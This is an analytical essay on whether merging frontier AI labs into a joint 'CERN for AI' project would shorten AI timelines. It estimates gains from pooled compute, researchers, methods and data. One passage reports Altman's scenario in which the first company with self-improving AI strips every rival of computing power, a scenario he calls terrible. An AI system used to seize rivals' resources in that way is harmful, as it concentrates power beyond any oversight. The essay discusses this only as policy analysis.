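# Whether pooling frontier AI resources would accelerate capabilities and shorten timelines

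## What would be pooled, and why critics expect it to speed AI up

A joint AI project, so far only a proposal, would develop the most advanced AI systems on behalf of several companies or states. Its members would pool the computing power, data, researchers and know-how that competitors now hold separately, and put them under one management. Its usual nickname is a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory near Geneva where European states jointly build and run particle accelerators. Supporters argue that a project without close rivals could take more care. Critics worry that pooling would shorten timelines, meaning the time until AI reaches a given level of capability. They argue that an organisation with everyone's resources could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than any single company would, leaving the world less time to prepare.

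In October 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told his staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* (Long Yue, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account. Under one proposal, a CERN-like institution would in effect merge the main AI companies, or combine their output, and supply new models to the cooperating countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, who suggested it about ten years ago. Under another, the companies would stay separate, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would enforce safety standards on them. Under the third, the first company whose AI can improve itself would use the resulting wealth to strip every rival of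 computing power. Altman called this scenario terrible and said he included it for completeness.

Altman favours the IAEA route. He also said that OpenAI must decide within a year which route to promote, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) also reports him saying that the company must not lose ground in the meantime. The press got these remarks second-hand, and in them Altman lists a merger as an option without backing it. At the end of November, he and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman publicly proposed a different plan that needs no merger. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that under this plan, the labs would agree on limits to how capable AI may become and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

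Hassabis has been more supportive. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if all the other big companies joined. He said "I think so", then described an international equivalent of CERN in which the best researchers would work together on the final steps to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. Hassabis added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least minimum standards. He has since lost some of his power to bring about a merger, because he stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

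### What a frontier lab uses

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. It needs compute, which is processing power from specialised chips in data centres. It uses some of this compute for training runs, the long computations that turn data into a model, some for experiments that help researchers design the next run, and a large part for answering customers' requests. It also needs data, including text, code, images, practice tasks with checkable answers, and records of how people use its products. Its researchers and engineers choose the experiments and keep the runs from failing. The lab also has its own methods, many of them unpublished. A better method gives the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress.

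Pooling would affect each of these inputs differently. Combining chips increases the total computing power available, provided that one training run can use them together. If one lab has a method that another lacks, sharing it takes almost no resources. Adding a second team of researchers may only repeat the first team's work.

Some resources might remain unshared even after a merger. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and one of the main advocates of pooling, thinks a joint project should at least try keeping different algorithmic secrets separate internally, so that a leaker or defector could take only some of them. He admits in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that this may be too ambitious. The labs also don't own everything worth pooling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to others, although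 OpenAI and Anthropic are growing their share. A merger of labs would therefore create the largest single developer but leave a great deal of hardware outside it.

### Why competition looks dangerous

The case for pooling starts from race pressure, the incentive to move faster because a rival may arrive first. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely, so careful developers fall behind careless ones. If the winner might turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, even responsible developers have reason to cut corners, and officials may come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AGI because lagging behind a rival seems worse. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

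Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they had cooperated. Some people inside the labs see it that way too. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, has argued that survival requires coordination to slow the race. After a security breach in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI to pause its training, Altman said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

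Brundage proposes a project with a lead so large that it can take its time. He argues that small projects could not then catch up, even if they disregarded safety completely. He also notes that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company at present, which may not be the one with the most capable models. Another argument for fewer projects applies even without racing. In the forum discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a commenter likens each attempt at AGI to a draw from an urn that holds some safe systems and some unsafe ones. If one unsafe system could be catastrophic, several developers would pose more risk than one, even if none of them rushed, because they would make more draws.

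People disagree about how harmful competition is. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, mentions benefits of competition that a merger would lose. Rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation could also make a race less intense without ending it. The commenter with the urn replied that the preceding year had shown no race to the top on safety, and little sharing of safety work directly relevant to products. The note concludes that centralising is probably harmful overall, mainly because it concentrates power, but calls the question very unclear.

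### The objection in steps

Even if competition is as harmful as its critics believe, pooling could make matters worse. The argument for this relies on the idea of a dangerous range, meaning the levels of capability at which a failure of control or of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) could be catastrophic.

1. A joint project would hold more compute, data, talent and unpublished methods than any lab holds now.
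2. A developer with more of these inputs makes faster progress.
3. The project would use its extra inputs to make models more capable, about as eagerly as the labs do today.
4. So the project would reach the dangerous range sooner than the labs would have.
5. An earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research, defences and law, and so raises the risk.

Step 4 follows from the three before it, and later sections test the other steps. The claim about size is mostly arithmetic, though the result depends on who joins and how much compute members must keep for their customers. The claim about progress is less certain, because doubling the number of researchers does not double the discoveries if many of them pursue the same ones. Forethought also expects a centralised project to bring more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation.

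Step 3 is easy to leave unstated, but it is the step that supporters of pooling most need to deny. Their whole case is that a developer without rivals would choose differently, or would work under a pace rule, a binding limit on how fast or how far capabilities may advance. Step 5 assumes that the date of arrival is what matters, which is also open to challenge.

Even some people who don't oppose pooling think it could speed AI up. Forethought treats a speed-up from what it calls "compute amalgamation" as the natural first guess about a merged American effort, then considers what might cancel it. Brundage, who advocates pooling, describes combining compute and insights about capabilities as "hitting the gas pedal". He puts this stage last in his plan, after secure data centres and an agreed approach to safety, because he thinks jumping straight to it would be a mistake. The newest capabilities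 would probably get stolen, and without a clear safety plan things could go wrong very easily as capabilities rose.

### Four different projects under one name

Whether the argument holds depends heavily on the kind of project, and "CERN for AI" can mean at least four different kinds.

The most ambitious is a replacement project, which takes the place of all the leading labs. *We can prevent AI disaster* presents the MAGIC (Multilateral AGI Consortium) proposal, which would ban high-risk AI development everywhere except at one international facility. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as a possible way out of a treaty that restricts AI. Members would develop AI together while everyone else stayed under the original restrictions. A replacement project pools as many resources as possible, so the first step of the objection is strongest here. But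 it also removes the rivals, and with them much of the reason to hurry, which makes the third step weakest if the ban on outsiders holds.

A project run by one country or alliance would keep most of the pooled resources but lose that advantage. Forethought examines this case in a note that defines centralising as merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the leader. The note equates "Western" with American, assuming that no developer outside the United States and China could plausibly reach AGI in time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a wider version, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, with access to advanced chips as a main reason to join. In both versions a foreign competitor remains, and it may respond by centralising its own effort. The objection is strongest here, because the project would have the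 inputs to go faster and a continuing reason to use them. National projects might also bring new money. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that American spending on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce a training run about two years ahead of schedule. That gain would come from the extra spending, which a government could in principle provide without merging any projects.

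One option is an additional project that would run alongside the existing labs. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants one for Europe, and its *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers" and argues that it could produce frontier models. Neither project would have the leading labs' resources, so the objection as stated mostly does not apply to either. The European budget is €10–12 billion a year, while Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. A project of that size would be unlikely to bring the dangerous range forward through its own work, but it could do so indirectly if other developers feared it as a competitor or copied its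 methods. It would also do little to relieve race pressure, which was the original reason for pooling.

Finally, a joint institute might do only safety research. Chatham House, the London think tank, notes that a CERN-like body studying the safety of frontier models would need privileged access to the labs' models and training data. Such an institute would pool expertise and some compute without competing to build more capable models itself. The objection that pooling speeds AI up barely applies here, except that a technique meant for safety might also make models more useful.

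Real proposals can move between these categories. Brundage's collaboration would begin as a small coalition of companies and countries and become the leading developer over time, so its effect on speed in the first year would be a poor guide to its effect in the fifth.

### Faster than what?

If three labs with equal resources merge, the new project has three times the resources of any one of them, but the total number of chips and researchers stays the same. The labs were already using those resources and learning from one another through publications, products and people who changed jobs. The merger lets them put all their resources into one training run and share every secret. It also leaves one independent attempt instead of three, and may reduce the investment that competition was attracting.

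A fair comparison sets the joint project against the competing industry as it would have developed without pooling. If the project would reach some level of capability in 2029, its effect on timelines depends on when the first separate lab would have reached that level, with all the compute it would have bought by then. Comparing the project with today's leading lab overstates how much pooling speeds up progress, because that lab will keep growing whether or not anyone merges. Comparing total resources understates the effect, because three labs training separate models don't get the single larger model that their combined chips could have trained.

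Pooling could change three quantities that bear on risk. The objection is about one of them, the date when some developer first enters the dangerous range. The others are the front-runner's lead over the next developer, measured in time, and how long the front-runner spends in that range before it builds anything more powerful.

In a hypothetical case without a merger, the leading lab enters the dangerous range in January 2030, three months ahead of a domestic rival, and hurries through it in six months. If the domestic labs merge, the joint project enters in July 2029 and its nearest competitor, now a foreign one, enters in January 2031, so the lead grows from three months to eighteen. If the project used all of that time for caution, it would leave the range in January 2031, six months later than the hurried lab would have, which is consistent with Forethought's suggestion that a faster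 start could allow a slower finish. If it hurried as the lab did, it would leave by January 2030, when the leading lab would only have been entering without a merger.

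## How much larger pooled compute would make training runs

Compute is the easiest pooled resource to measure, because companies disclose some of their chip spending and data-centre power use. A merger creates no new chips, so its effect on training runs depends on how much of the combined compute the leading lab already has.

### Who uses the chips

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia processor. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 because it can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the newest lab-by-lab estimates, which are for December 2025. OpenAI then used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs about 1 million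 and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The total is about 6.1 million, so a merger of all five would have had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. We call this multiple *k*.

The estimate is rough because Google and Meta don't publish how much of their hardware goes to their AI labs. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million. At the top of that range, DeepMind would have been the leader and *k* would have been only 2.8. With five labs, *k* can reach 5 only if they are all the same size. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic has been shrinking. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the year.

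Adding China's compute would raise *k* only a little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, while five American cloud and internet companies own more than 70%. If a global project combined all of those Chinese chips with the five American labs' compute, *k* would rise from 3.5 to 4.1.

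The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia in 2024–25, which would have bought roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, uses a broader count. It puts China's share of the compute in use at 14% at the end of 2024, partly because it includes chips in Malaysia and Singapore. Even at 14%, *k* for a global project would be below 5. A global project would therefore have only a little more compute than an American one, and the bigger difference between them would be whether a foreign rival remains.

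Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Many of those outside the labs are used to serve cloud customers or to select the posts and adverts people see. A project that requisitioned all 16 million would have a *k* of about 9, but it would have to shut down everything else that compute is used for.

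### From size to time

Suppose the leading lab's compute grows by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it has *g*ᵗ times as much as today. A merged project with *k* times the lab's compute has that much already, so its head start is the *t* at which *g*ᵗ = *k*:

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

With *k* = 4 and *g* = 3.4, this is 1.39 / 1.22, or about 1.1 years. The growth rate comes from Dean's forecast, in which the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold. The forecast has been close so far. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. Dean's projected shares for the end of 2027 imply a similar value of *k*, about 3.3 for the five American labs and 3.9 with China's AGI effort added.

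More recent figures give a slightly smaller gain. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. With *k* = 3.5 and *g* = 4, the merger would make a training run of a given size possible 11 months earlier.

Growth may not stay that fast. A lab's compute can grow faster than the industry's only while there are chips owned by others left to rent, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by the newsletter writer taekim, reports that OpenAI told investors it plans to go from 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 to 30 gigawatts by 2030. If chips keep improving at their recent pace, that also implies roughly 2.5-fold growth in compute a year. The same merger would then save 16 months, because the leading lab would take longer to reach the merged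 scale by itself.

| Whose compute the project has | Million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | *k* | Months gained if *g* = 4 | Months gained if *g* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 3.3 | 1.9 | 6 | 8 |
| Five American labs | 6.1 | 3.5 | 11 | 16 |
| Five American labs and all Chinese-owned chips | 7.1 | 4.1 | 12 | 18 |
| All AI chips running worldwide | 16 | 9.2 | 19 | 29 |

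These are upper limits, since they assume that the project can use its chips as efficiently as the leading lab uses its own. Errors in *k* matter less than they seem to, because the time gained depends on the logarithm of *k*. If compute grows fourfold a year, doubling the pooled compute gains only another six months. Compute grows very fast even without pooling. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

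The merger also raises compute only once, without raising its growth rate. A project that gains 11 months on the day of the merger is still 11 months ahead five years later if its compute grows as fast as the leading lab's would have without the merger. If growth instead slowed from fourfold to threefold a year, as it might if investment depends on competition, the head start would disappear in a little over four years.

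### What an "AI Manhattan Project" would add

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an "AI Manhattan Project" would gain about two years, roughly twice the estimated gain from merging the five labs. The difference comes from Epoch's assumptions.

Epoch AI considered a hypothetical project, started by the US government, that would pool private AI resources and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo at about 0.8%, or $244 billion. The main calculation assumes three years of spending at the Apollo level, with 80% going to hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. It also assumes that the chips run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed. The result is a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic unit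 of computing work), several thousand times as large as GPT-4's and "around 2 years ahead of schedule".

That estimate measures the effect of new money, since the calculation includes no lab's existing chips. A private company with $732 billion to spend over three years would produce the same estimate. As a check, Epoch AI also projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that a national project took over most American AI hardware. This gave 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second calculation involves pooling, but on a much larger scale than a merger of labs, because it includes chips that the labs don't use.

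Epoch AI also briefly considers consolidation alone, estimating that it would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and probably bring scaling forward by about a year. This is the estimate to compare with the table, and the two agree well, since a *k* of 4.5 and fourfold annual growth give 13 months. Getting two years ahead at that growth rate would take 16 times the leading lab's compute, which no merger of five labs could supply.

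An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year looked enormous in 2025 but looks less so now. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud and internet companies expect to make nearly $700 billion of AI capital investments in 2026, almost three times that budget, although some of the money pays for maintenance and future capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a long-term total for a single lab that exceeds two years of Apollo-scale spending. A government would now need far more than $244 billion a year to get two years ahead.

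Public money would matter more if private money ran short, which is possible. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that the big cloud companies' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year.

Epoch AI names several limits to its estimate. A huge increase in scale requires test runs and experiments, which take time however many chips a project has. This may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. A war over Taiwan might lead a government to launch such a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. Buying so many chips could also raise their price. The estimate runs to the end of 2027 and assumes three years of spending, so its dates no longer fit a project that has not started.

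### Customers and experiments

A merged project could not put all its chips into one training run. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers and the other half for research and development, which includes training. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If Anthropic's split was already similar at the end of 2025, it had nearly as much compute for research as OpenAI, despite having a third fewer chips.

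If the project kept all its members' customers and divided its compute much as the leading lab does, *k* for research would stay close to 3.5. It could gain more by dropping customers. For a lab like OpenAI, moving every chip to research would double its research compute, equivalent to another six months of fourfold annual growth. But OpenAI could do that without merging with anyone, and customers' payments help fund its next chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies also run some labs' models in their own products, on chips that the labs may not be able to switch to research. Including or excluding such chips can change the estimates by about 10–25%.

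Labs then divide what remains between final training runs and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and that other labs did much the same. Dean's forecast assumed nearly the opposite for a leading company in 2025, with 40% of all compute going to training runs and only 5% to research experiments. Epoch AI's estimate draws on later evidence, and if it is right, the labs were already choosing to use most of their research compute for many smaller jobs.

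Outsiders still can't calculate *k* for training alone. Anthropic has begun to publish some of its figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research compute in one week of July, but neither that figure nor the 6% for safety separates training runs from experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regular audited disclosures that would list serving customers, capabilities work, other research and idle chips separately, but those categories would still combine training runs with experiments.

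### Chips that don't work well together

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of the data and then combine their results before the next step. If some chips or the links between them are slower, the other chips have to wait. A merger of the five labs would pool Nvidia processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which need different software and sit in data centres far apart.

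Even a single lab may struggle to use all its chips for one run. Dean noted in 2025 that OpenAI rented chips from at least three providers and seemed to have one central cluster of about 100,000 H100s. He thought OpenAI's sites were probably not connected well enough to support a larger run than that cluster could handle.

If a run has to fit inside one data centre, a merger hardly helps, because the largest data centre stays the same size. The largest in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. SpaceXAI has the least compute of the five labs, so a merger could give a better-resourced team access to the biggest site. Labs can already get some of this access by renting, and Anthropic has agreed to rent all of the older Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Waiting also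 helps. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the capacity of the largest single site doubles every seven months, which would more than triple it in a year.

If the project could use its combined chips only half as efficiently as OpenAI uses its own, *k* would fall from 3.5 to about 1.8, and the time gained at fourfold growth would fall from 11 months to 5. At 28% of OpenAI's efficiency, the project would gain no time and would do just as well to train on OpenAI's old fleet alone.

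The losses should be smaller for some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that developers use reinforcement learning after a model has learned from a large body of text, to teach it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Separate sites can run the attempts on whatever chips they have and send back the results. Dean expected the stages after initial training to grow from half of all training compute in 2025 to more than 90% in 2027. If that happens, having chips spread across many sites will be much less of a handicap.

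The project could instead put its chips in one place, but that site would need enough power for all of them. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, the five labs' chips at the end of 2025 would have needed almost 7 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch AI found that building a power plant of more than 3 gigawatts has typically taken about five years. But it thought a national project could get 7.4 gigawatts by taking over planned gas-fired capacity or requisitioning nearby plants, and that the project would therefore run short of chips before power.

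An ordinary merger would not have those powers. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre also costs $38 billion up front, although a project that reused its chips would save much of that. Time is the harder problem, because at fourfold growth the leading lab would match the five labs' combined compute after 11 months anyway. If a new site took longer than that to build, the head start would be gone before the site opened.

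### Training runs far below the limit

All these calculations concern the largest run a developer could do. Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that frontier labs often train far below that limit. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

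Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, running at 40% of its rated speed, could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days. A tenth of the fleet could do it in less than a month. Anthropic could therefore have attempted a training run of this size without chips from other labs.

Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, in its Mythos and Fable lines, may have used more compute. backslashN's post says the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't leave out a large second stage of training. Even a model that took ten times as much compute, 10²⁷ FLOP, would have needed the whole fleet for only 24 days.

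Labs may have good reasons to stay below the limit. Larger models generally cost more to run for customers, and every chip in a long training run is one that researchers can't use for experiments. A joint project would face the same choice. If it also preferred smaller runs, the 11 months would measure only how much sooner a very large run became possible, and the next advance in capabilities might come forward by much less.

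A project with 3.5 times as many chips could also speed up progress by testing many more ideas at once, even if it never trained a larger model. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms but calls compute an important foundation for AI research.

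## What merging researchers, methods and data would add

A merger would give a joint project more researchers, more unpublished methods and more data, as well as more chips for experiments. None of these turns into progress one for one. Economists relate the rate of discovery to the effort behind it with a research production function, and its simplest form is:

rate of progress ∝ (research effort)^λ

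Effort here combines the researchers' work with the compute they use for experiments, and λ is an exponent no greater than one. Four times the effort gives four times the progress if λ = 1, but only twice the progress if λ = 0.5. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply a fuller version of this model to AI labs and call the shortfall a parallelization penalty. It arises because parallel teams pursue the same ideas and some experiments can't start until others have finished.

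Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI labs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why it is hard to measure even for the whole economy. If a field slows down while its workforce grows, it is hard to tell from the data whether researchers are getting in each other's way or the easy discoveries are gone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an exponent of 0.5 for research compute but lists it as an assumption. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, and the answer for both is almost exactly what we would need to forecast the effect of a merger.

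### Four labs become one

If four labs of equal size learn nothing from one another and λ is 0.5, a merged project would have four times the effort of a single lab and progress twice as fast, because 4^0.5 = 2.

The doubling would not last, because discoveries tend to get harder to find as a field advances, but the project would keep a head start. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort at frontier labs triples every year, so a single lab would reach the merged project's level of effort after ln 4 / ln 3 = 1.26 years, or 15 months. In the standard model of research, published by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, the merged project would be about 8 months ahead of a single lab after one year and 11 months ahead after two. Its head start would never exceed 15 months. A higher λ makes the head start build up faster but doesn't change its final size.

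Real labs learn from one another, which shrinks the gain from merging. Suppose findings take a year to reach other labs and research effort triples yearly. The findings a lab receives then come from research a third of today's size. Each lab benefits from its own effort plus a third of each of its three rivals', for a total of 2. The merged project's effort of 4 is only twice as large, so the project moves 1.4 times as fast as a separate lab.

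| Delay before findings reach rivals | Merged project's initial speed, relative to a separate lab | Largest head start |
|---|---|---|
| They never arrive | 2.0 | 15 months |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 8 months |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 4 months |
| 3 months | 1.1 | 2 months |
| No delay | 1.0 | None |

These figures assume that the labs find different things. If all four make the same discoveries at about the same time, they learn little from each other's results. The gain from merging is then closer to the top row, because a joint project could have put three of the four teams on other work.

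The months gained by merging methods do not add to the months that pooled compute would gain on the largest training run. A project 11 months ahead in training compute and 4 months ahead in methods would be between 4 and 11 months ahead overall.

### How quickly methods leak

A merger adds nothing where every lab already has a method, and much of what labs use was public from the start. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues the methods used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. One of these methods, FlashAttention, speeds up a core step of language models by moving less data in and out of memory. Developing it took an estimated 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and its inventors published it in 2022.

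Labs guard their newer methods more closely. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, weighed a similar concern before publishing figures on how well the company's models predict text, since they show competitors where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, a merger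 would give the other labs more efficient training methods.

People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, for example. An engineer who leaves can't legally take the code or data, but will remember which ideas worked and which failed, and failures rarely appear in papers.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, passes on abilities more than methods. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official as saying Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

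The gaps between leading developers are short. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best closed models. In November 2026, Epoch AI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released eight days earlier. These short gaps don't prove that methods leak quickly, because labs that share nothing would also stay close together if they kept making the same discoveries independently. In that case, merging them would save a great deal of repeated work.

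One episode gives a rough idea of the delay. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread running since 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares labs' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this was the same speed-up a year later. Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, so the idea spread within about five months, but getting the full benefit apparently took longer.

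If important methods typically take 5 to 12 months to spread, and minor ones spread faster, the table suggests that four merged labs would gain 2 to 8 months. This estimate depends heavily on one episode, and METR explains Anthropic's speed-up differently.

### Where the gain would come from

Part of the gain would come from not running the same experiment four times. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so savings on them would apply to most of the research budget. If, for illustration, 30% of each lab's research repeats what the other three labs are also doing, a merger of the four would free three-quarters of that, or about 22% of their combined effort. This would be equivalent to having 29% more effort, which would raise the speed of progress by about 14% with λ = 0.5. Some repetition is useful,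 though, because it catches flukes.

Combining unpublished methods would bring a one-time gain. If using every lab's methods together halved the compute needed for a given capability, the gain would equal about 5 months of ordinary progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 8 months if it improves threefold. But the methods may not combine, since two labs may have found different fixes for the same inefficiency. In that case, the project would use the better one.

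A few specialists may matter more than their number suggests. Someone who can keep a training run on 100,000 chips from failing helps only one company today, but could help the whole project after a merger. But such people have limited time, and a project several times larger would bring several times as many problems. Headcounts can't show how large this effect is, and Whitfill and Wu's staffing data don't separate researchers from sales or operations staff.

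Pooling would also allow larger experiments, which some methods need to show their value. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵, so a lab that could test it only on small models might discard it. DeepSeek is a real example. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million, on more powerful chips, for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at scale.

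However, merging the five American labs would give the project only 3.5 times as much compute as the leading lab has. If a smooth curve connects Davidson's two invented points, making a run 3.5 times as large would increase the benefit of mixture of experts by only about 15%. Frontier labs can already run experiments large enough to reveal most such effects.

Merging would bring these gains but lose independent attempts. Suppose four labs each try a different approach to a hard problem, and each has a 30% chance of solving it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A joint project that put everyone on the most promising approach would have to raise its chance of success from 30% to 76% to do as well. More people and chips might achieve that if the approach is sound, but they won't help if it cannot work.

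The history of reasoning models shows the value of separate judgement. OpenAI moved ahead in 2024 because it had backed a method that Anthropic had not yet developed as far. DeepSeek had fewer good chips than its American rivals, so it had more reason to look for ways to use them efficiently. A single management might have made either choice, but it would have had only one chance to do so. A merged project could instead keep several teams with separate budgets and let them disagree. Forethought mentions that teams inside one project could race each other, which would preserve some variety but also keep some of the duplication the merger was supposed to remove.

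### Pooling data

The labs start from much the same public text, so pooling it would add little. They differ more in what they collect themselves. OpenAI has an enormous record of ChatGPT conversations, Google has YouTube and search, and Meta and SpaceXAI have social networks. OpenAI and Anthropic also have records of coding agents attempting real work, including the failures. Each lab also has its own unpublished code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that the text for the prediction test Pachocki published came from OpenAI's own codebase.

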